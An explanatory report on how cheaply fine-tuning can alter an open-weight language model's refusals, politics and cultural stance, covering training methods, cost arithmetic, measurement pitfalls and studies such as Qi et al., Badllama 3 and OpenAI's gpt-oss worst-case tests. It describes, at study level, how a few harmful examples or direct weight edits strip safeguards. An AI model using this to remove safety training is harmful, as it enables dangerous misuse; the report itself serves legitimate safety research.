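# How cheaply fine-tuning can change the values, cultural stance or safety behaviour of an open-weight language model

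## Open weights, fine-tuning and how a model's values are measured

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the billions of numbers the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. Fine-tuning means training them further on a dataset far smaller than the one the developer started with. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model a company's product range or a language it handles badly. Fine-tuning can also change which requests a model refuses, the political slant of its answers and whose customs it treats as the default. Researchers can measure how much data, computing and money each change takes, though the answer depends a good deal on what they count as a change.

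### What comes with the download

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Developers release them with a description of the network's layout and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the units the model works on (often a word or part of a word). They usually keep the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A few developers release more, including Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who in *Olmo 3* released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of their models along with the final weights.

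People can change a model's values without its original training data, because fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples. The more important difference between open-weight and closed models is who controls the machine they run on. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can add filters and patch or withdraw the model. Meta released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, alongside its Llama 3 models, but a person running Llama 3 at home decides whether to use it, and Meta cannot recall their copy.

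Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) used a different index and put the lag at about four months since January. The lag may be longer on hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, while a British government institute cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts it at four to seven. An undated comparison, *how far behind are open models*, found a longer lag on benchmarks with private questions (8 to 10 months)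 than on those with public ones (4 to 6 months).

### Ability from pretraining, behaviour from post-training

Developers build these models in two stages, as Meta's Llama Team (2024) describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and picks up the structure of language and a great deal of knowledge about the world. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, and Meta adds most of its safety measures at this stage. Meta published both the pretrained model and the post-trained "Instruct" model.

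Post-training takes much less time and data than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days on up to 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors to pretrain their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days to post-train it, and they spent much of those 9 days trying different settings. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of text for pretraining and, for post-training, 939,000 example answers, 378,000 comparison pairs and 29,900 reinforcement learning problems.

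The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies all of a model's ability and post-training only selects a manner of responding. For years it was too vague to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, and how much shorter that program becomes when it can call a trained model. The true minimum can't be computed, so the researchers looked for short programs that work and treated their lengths as upper bounds. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes got strong performance out of a model. However, getting the best scores from a model with pretraining alone typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude.

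Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite critics of the hypothesis, who point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a lot of further training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had already learned everything in pretraining. The new definition partly accommodates the objection by treating the size of the program and the score it reaches as a trade-off. But the experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, not values, so they are suggestive at best about refusals or politics. Pretraining and post-training also overlap in practice. Meta filtered unsafe websites out of its pretraining text, and its post-training improved coding and reasoning as well as conduct.

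### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Each training example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate these answers, so if the answers are refusals of a certain kind of request, it becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

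Often it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from such comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe, people first compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training pushes it towards those that score well. Where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can use that check as the reward. Left alone, this process tends to drag the model towards odd text that happens to please the scorer. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

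maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the new model's probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If a model used to decline a certain prompt 90% of the time and answer it 10% of the time, and now does each half the time, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Identical models score zero. The measure is not symmetrical (swapping old and new in this example gives 0.37), so a published figure means little without its direction. When fine-tuning penalises this divergence, the number β sets how strong the penalty is.

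Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a reward model and without generating answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which leaves a single loss to minimise for each pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(β(a − b))

Here a is the logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, a and b are both zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as a − b grows, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get more weight. Since the loss depends only on this difference, DPO can reduce it while making both answers less likely, provided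 the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning differ in what they reward. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) concerns which numbers get changed, and it works with any of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W and train a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. After training, the user can add BA into W permanently, or keep it as a separate file and swap it for another.

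Using LoRA on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would then take 354 gigabytes, including the base model, rather than 35 terabytes. This makes it practical to keep one base model and many small files, each of which makes it behave differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, change the weight matrices in different ways, and that a model trained with LoRA loses less of what it could do before.

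### Why fine-tuning is cheap

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, according to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running the model forwards takes 2 of these, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many.

Take an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 examples of 500 tokens each, and let the model go through the set five times. That makes 250,000 tokens. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens is 60 million times as much. The speed that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter model, 7,700 tokens per second on each processor, and their price of $2 per processor-hour turn this into time and money:

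| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 250,000 |
| Operations | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time on one processor | about 541,000 hours | about 32 seconds |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1.1 million | about 2 cents |

These figures are idealised. An 8-billion-parameter model runs a little slower than a 7-billion one, a hobbyist's setup is less efficient than a laboratory's, and loading the model may take longer than training it. Even if the fine-tuning estimate is a hundred times too low, the cost is two dollars. Pretraining can also use more than 15 trillion tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

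Fine-tuning is cheap mainly because the dataset is tiny. LoRA contributes less. Even when it trains only 0.8% of the weights, it needs about two thirds of the computing of full fine-tuning, because every token still has to pass through the whole network in both directions. It skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights, which is roughly 2 of the 6 operations per weight for each token. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, summarising work by Thinking Machines Lab, also gives a figure of about 67%, and adds that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning. LoRA's larger saving is in memory, which determines whether the job fits on hardware someone already owns.

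### Scoring refusals, politics and culture

"Values" covers at least three things that fine-tuning can change separately. For example, a model may stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its political views, or it may shift to the right on taxation and still refuse the same requests. Each needs its own test before and after fine-tuning.

To measure refusals, the tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share it declines. The attack success rate is the share it answers, as scored by a person or another language model using written criteria. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor real answers. If a model declines 5 requests out of 100, gives 60 real answers and produces 35 that are vague, wrong or incoherent, its refusal rate of 5% looks like a total loss of safeguards, but its attack success rate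 is 60%. A lenient judge might also count half of those 35 as successes, and a judge without specialist knowledge can mistake a confident wrong answer for a dangerous one. With only 100 requests, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Neither rate shows whether the model now refuses harmless questions. Testing that requires a separate set of innocent requests that sound alarming. It is well established that refusal rates can fall after very few training examples, but it is harder to determine how dangerous the resulting answers are.

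There are two common ways to test a model's political stance. In a questionnaire, the model agrees or disagrees with statements on topics such as tax, immigration or abortion, and the tester converts its answers into a position, often on a left–right scale. This is quick and easy to repeat, but it forces a choice that users might never see, since a model that ticks "agree" may write a balanced essay when someone asks for its view. The other method is to collect free text and have a judge rate its slant. This is closer to real use, but the rating depends on the judge's own idea of what counts as centrist, and a language model acting as judge has political leanings too. With either method, the scale depends on the country, so a position on health insurance that counts as left-wing in the United States may be widely accepted in Germany.

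Cultural profile is the hardest to measure, and researchers mostly borrow methods from social science. The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked representative samples in 120 countries and territories the same questions about religion, family, authority and trust. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart. They converted each model's answers into a point on an established two-dimensional map, with one axis running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The score for each country is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

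Those were closed models and nobody fine-tuned them, but the study shows the limits of the measure. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland raised the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change the score as much as one might hope training would, so fine-tuning results based on survey answers should be compared with that cheaper alternative. The map is also coarse. It reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so models that disagree on particular questions can land on the same point, and a national average doesn't show disagreement within the country. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings of the prompt to steady the results, but all ten were in English. They also caution that a model's survey answers may not predict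 what it does in everyday conversation. This seems the most serious limitation, because everyday conversation is what a client or a government adapting a model would care about.

None of these scores shows whether the model still works. A model damaged by training may stop refusing because it can no longer produce a coherent answer, and its refusal rate will look the same as that of a capable model whose safeguards have been removed. Careful studies therefore also test capabilities such as school mathematics, programming, answering exam questions and following detailed instructions. Many also report KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts, which can detect changes that no benchmark covers. However, KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. The average over thousands of ordinary prompts can also stay close to zero even when the model's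 behaviour on a few sensitive prompts has completely reversed.

### Where the money and effort go

Because the computing costs only pennies, other expenses make up most of the total. Writing the 100 examples takes nearly 17 hours if a person spends ten minutes on each. Using existing datasets, published survey results or another model's output can cut that time to almost nothing, but may lower the quality of the examples.

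The cost of expertise is harder to estimate. Free software now handles the mechanics of fine-tuning, but choosing the settings is still partly trial and error, even for professionals. Ettinger and colleagues ran their SFT stage with four learning rates, and say the theory of post-training is too undeveloped for them to avoid such experiments. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named difficulty in fine-tuning or customising open models as a challenge, and the same share named difficulty in evaluating or comparing them. The most common challenge, at 27%, was high infrastructure or computing costs, though that covers running a model for customers as well as training it.

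The cost of checking the result is the easiest to leave out of a headline figure. Answering a thousand test questions at 500 tokens each takes 500,000 tokens, twice as many as the training run in the example above. Generating a token takes about a third of the operations of training on one, but the tester has to run the questions both before and after fine-tuning, so testing takes about a third more computation than training. This still costs only pennies. The expensive part is paying people to read enough of the answers to know whether the judge can be trusted, and for a cultural profile those people have to know the culture.

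## How little training it takes to remove refusals

In 2023 researchers used ten training examples to remove most of a commercial model's refusals, for less than 20 cents. The processor time needed has since fallen from hours to minutes, and fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a model with 405 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals too, though less strongly and much less predictably. Giving a model dangerous abilities it didn't have before costs far more than removing its refusals, and when OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, the model gained fairly little.

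### Ten examples for 20 cents

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train on OpenAI's servers, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2 7B Chat. They tested both models before and after fine-tuning with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rates below count only answers rated 5, a fairly strict measure.

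| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
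| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Ten harmful examples caused nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of refusals, and the differences between 10, 50 and 100 examples are small enough to be chance. Llama-2 needed more data, but fifty examples had as much effect as a hundred. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took five gradient steps, or adjustments to the weights. None of the training requests appeared in the test, so the models had started to answer harmful requests in general rather than repeating memorised answers.

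The identity-shifting examples were ten handwritten conversations that contained no harmful content but trained the model to put obedience first. The number of examples doesn't fully describe the amount of training, because the results also depended on the number of passes through them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's was 54.2% after three passes, peaked at 72.1% after five and then fell slightly.

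Qi and colleagues placed the same opening instruction before the user's message in training and in testing. Each dataset had its own instruction, which is why the starting scores differ from row to row. The instruction alone did very little, since both original models scored 0% with the one for the identity-shifting data. But the scores after training were also measured with the instruction included, so a user who leaves it out may get more refusals.

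### From hundreds of hours to minutes

Meta's next generation of models, Llama 3, was no harder to change. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor, for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Newer methods reduced the times to 1 minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. Volkov estimates that this kind of job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

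This isn't a controlled comparison, because the earlier figures come from other models and Volkov's training sets, with about 5,000 or 18,000 question-and-answer pairs, were far larger than those Qi and colleagues used. Much of the saving comes from software that made all fine-tuning more efficient, for example by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, so the fall probably doesn't reflect weaker safety training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a hundred examples instead of thousands would take about half a minute, based on the earlier estimate for a model of that size.

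Volkov reports that the altered models lost almost no accuracy on standard multiple-choice exams. On HarmBench, a collection of 510 harmful requests, they scored about as high as the best recorded attacks. However, the HarmBench scores count any attempt to answer, even a nonsensical one. Volkov says only that the harmful answers "look reasonably good to the naked eye".

Removing refusals already took little processor time then, but it now takes less skill. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, and became much easier in the months before May 2026. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, describes researchers doing it to Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 with ready-made tools. One popular technique edits the weights directly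 and needs no training.

Only one person has to remove a model's refusals. As Volkov points out, that person can share the result as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. Somebody published a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals 20 days after Meta released the model, and everyone else then only had to download it.

### Does the gap grow with the size of the model?

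Qi and colleagues' open-weight model had 7 billion parameters. A larger model's refusals might be harder to remove, or the model might simply be able to give more harmful information once they are gone. To test this, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned ten models on the same set of 51 harmful requests and full answers. Five were Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

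They measured compliance and knowledge separately. For compliance, they asked open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks (1,111 in all), and an automated judge decided whether the model had complied. For knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. These questions are harmless in themselves, but the answers tend to go along with dangerous expertise. Rather than ask the model to reply, the researchers checked which of the four options it considered most probable, so a refusal couldn't hide what it knew. They then combined the two scores:

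effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, but with their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy changed little and ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

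If fine-tuning raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both ends of that range, the gap is 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, for the largest. The gap grows with size because larger models know more, and it would grow even if refusals were equally easy to remove at every size. The formula may understate the growth, because a model that knows nothing still gets 25% on a four-option test. If the models guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the share of questions they really know doubles from 40% to 80%.

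The size of the effect is uncertain. The five Llama models come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with far more dangerous requests than the other four before any modification, which makes its gap smaller. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open-ended questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if this assumption is wrong, and that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

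Their tests also showed a drop in quality that multiple-choice exams miss. On 100 harmless trivia questions, a judge usually rated the fine-tuned models' written answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals'. The drop was smaller in larger models. It also appeared when the researchers trained on harmless data, so it seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning rather than from the loss of refusals. Editing the weights directly did not noticeably reduce quality. Volkov's finding of almost no loss is based only on exams, so it may understate the drop.

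Larger models need more hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues used eight Nvidia H100 processors, and had to compress the 405-billion-parameter model to 8 bits per parameter before they could fine-tune it. At the price of $2 per processor-hour used earlier, such a machine costs $16 an hour, which is more than a hobbyist's graphics card costs to run but still affordable.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that training on even one prompt had weakened safety in 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including on kinds of request that the training didn't cover. Training on one prompt can still take many steps, so the result doesn't show that little computing is needed.

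### Losing refusals by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a particular job and have no reason to think about its refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this ordinary kind of fine-tuning with harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions about images. After a single pass through them, Llama-2's attack success rate rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from about 5% to 24% with Dolly and 32% with Alpaca. These effects were much weaker than that of ten harmful examples, and took thousands of times as much data. Still, a company that tested its chatbot's safety only before fine-tuning would overestimate how safe the final product was.

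In both models, and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A model that averages 16% can therefore do much worse on the requests that matter to a particular business. More aggressive training settings weakened refusals further, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

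Later work found the same pattern in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites results for Llama-2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B after training on Alpaca, and for Llama-2 7B after training only on school mathematics. It also cites a finding by Li and colleagues that training on long step-by-step reasoning can reduce safety even more.

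For their own experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly. They cut both datasets to 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, with no safety-related questions. They trained every combination five times, with five passes each, and saved the model after every pass. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of the requests after training on either dataset. The size of the rise is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how much safety training the models had to lose. The paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions that have had only pretraining.

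They then kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these reduced safety far less. With Dolly's questions, the model was slightly safer after one pass than before training, but slightly less safe by the end. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. Something about unfamiliar answers matters, whether their content or their format. Training on answers the model already finds probable may also barely change the weights, leaving less opportunity for harm. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

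He, Xia and Henderson (2024), cited by Fraser and colleagues, searched ordinary datasets for the harmless examples that weaken safety most, and found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to be the worst. If that holds generally, training a model on product specifications or worked calculations is riskier than training it on prose, although a reviewer would probably consider specifications and calculations especially innocent.

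Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which then fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests than before. A safety evaluation appeared in OpenAI's training log, and the researchers suspect that the company adds protections during or after training. They trained for five passes, which cost $17.42 with Alpaca and $37.95 with Dolly, so less training doesn't explain the result. A developer that keeps control of its model can repair some of the damage from fine-tuning, but a downloaded model gets no such repair automatically.

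### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how reliable scores like these are. They gave each model the same 440 requests five times, with some randomness in its choice of words, as in everyday use. The scores varied from run to run, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. A researcher who trained and tested the model only once could have published either figure. This variation hardly matters for the claim that ten harmful examples raise a score from 2% to 89%, but it matters a great deal for claims about harmless data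 or about a safeguard that lowers the score by five points.

Other results depend on choices that papers may not report prominently. Choosing words more randomly raised the average score of the Llama models but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. Studies disagree about whether further passes through harmless data reduce safety further. Qi and colleagues saw a slight improvement between one pass and five, Lyu and colleagues saw a general decline in safety, and Fraser and colleagues found that safety either declined further or stayed the same.

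SORRY-Bench's judge, a language model, is another source of error. It counted a vague remark about the economy as fulfilling a request for insults. Fraser and colleagues therefore measured how toxic the answers to hate-speech requests were. Mistral's answers became more toxic after fine-tuning, while the toxicity of Llama's changed little even though the model was fulfilling more requests.

Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot help" is a worse way to count refusals than having a language model grade the answers. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 school maths problems and used another company's language model to grade its refusals. It rejected phrase matching because that method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style. A model that has just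 learned to write like a maths textbook may still decline in different words, and a phrase search would wrongly count that as a loss of safety. Of the eleven earlier ways of measuring attack success that Volkov surveyed, two relied on phrase matching. The Qwen study also repeated the training five times with fresh samples, and tested 350 innocent requests alongside 420 harmful ones to catch a model that refuses the wrong things.

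### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two parts, the first of which was removing refusals. Further training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%, with no loss on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The danger from a model that answers every request still depends on how much its answers help someone cause harm.

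The second job was to make the model better at biology and hacking. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. That budget is an assumption, not a measured price, but it gives a rough idea of how much larger the scale is than Volkov's $2.50. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on specialist datasets and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

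They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

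Removing a model's refusals can easily look like adding an ability. On one biology test, which asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. Refusals were rare on another test, finding errors in laboratory protocols, which depends more on skill. The retrained model still did worse than human experts on it, even though its training had targeted that weakness.

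Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking ability. The original model never refused in these tests, so removing refusals made no difference. Training on a few hundred hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures came from mismanaging time, struggling with tools or dropping promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already had a lot of general training as an agent before release, and the hacking puzzles didn't fix these faults.

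OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, OpenAI reserves this label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also say that a determined attacker might do better, partly because the team used small training sets and simple tools. But the team didn't retrain the rival open-weight models used for comparison, which makes those models look weaker than they could be and exaggerates whatever gpt-oss added.

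The result makes sense because a model gets most of its capabilities from pretraining, and they are already in the weights when someone downloads it. A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make them accessible, and extensive further training adds little. The danger of removing refusals therefore depends mainly on how capable the original model is, and a reassuring test of one model doesn't show that its successors are safe. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single step looking alarming.

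### Large models in 2026

Open-weight models are now much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. On narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February.

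Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyber attacks without human help, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The cost of removing refusals matters less for a model like this, because its refusals prevent so little. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

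*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports two further results from Anthropic's tests. With its safety restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set. In a separate test, it wrote working attacks on known weaknesses in web browsers in 12% of attempts. A model that always complies can therefore still fail at most hard tasks, although a 12% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

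People share altered models in large numbers. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In May, Michigan Public reported over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, but it looked only at models altered by editing the weights directly, so the two counts may not cover the same models. Counting by tag is also imprecise, because one altered model can appear several times in different file formats, and a model that lost its refusals by accident has no tag. The number of uploads also doesn't show how many people use these models, or for what.

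The altered models include versions of several large 2026 releases, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1. Their quality is uncertain because the figures usually come from the people who upload the models. The creator of one altered GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

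## Why safety training gives way under further training

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a handful of examples can undo a developer's safety training. Different explanations concern the opening words of an answer, the model's internal state, its weights, the path that training takes through the space of possible weights, and the small size of safety datasets relative to pretraining data. Most of these explanations could be true at once, but they differ on some testable points, such as whether extra safety training makes refusals more or less durable.

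### The first few words

Once a language model has begun an answer with "I cannot", the rest is nearly always a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training relies on this, changing the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaving those of later tokens much as they were after pretraining.

Safety training only has to teach a model to start a refusal, because a pretrained model can already complete one. Llama-2 7B Chat, which has had safety training, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version with only pretraining answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully. When its answers were made to start with a stock refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4%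 to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

They also measured KL divergence at each position in an answer. They fed the chat model and the pretrained model the same harmful answer, token by token, and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it in much the same way as a model with no safety training.

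This happens because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of producing the first token of a harmful answer and a 10% chance of continuing from there, for an overall chance of 5%. Cutting the chance of the first token to 0.1% lowers the overall chance to 0.01%, even though the chance of continuing is still 10%. Ordinary safety training does little to lower the chance of continuing. The example refusals people write don't start partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalized.

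Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses the effects of safety training at the start of the answer, where they are most concentrated. The chat model gives compliant openings a very low probability, so those tokens produce the largest errors and the largest adjustments to the weights. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the answer.

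The best evidence that the opening tokens matter comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. With this penalty, the attack success rate after training on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training. After harmless training on summarising dialogues, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries scored almost as well. Anyone who downloads a model can leave this penalty out, so the result is more useful for explaining why safety training gives way than for preventing it.

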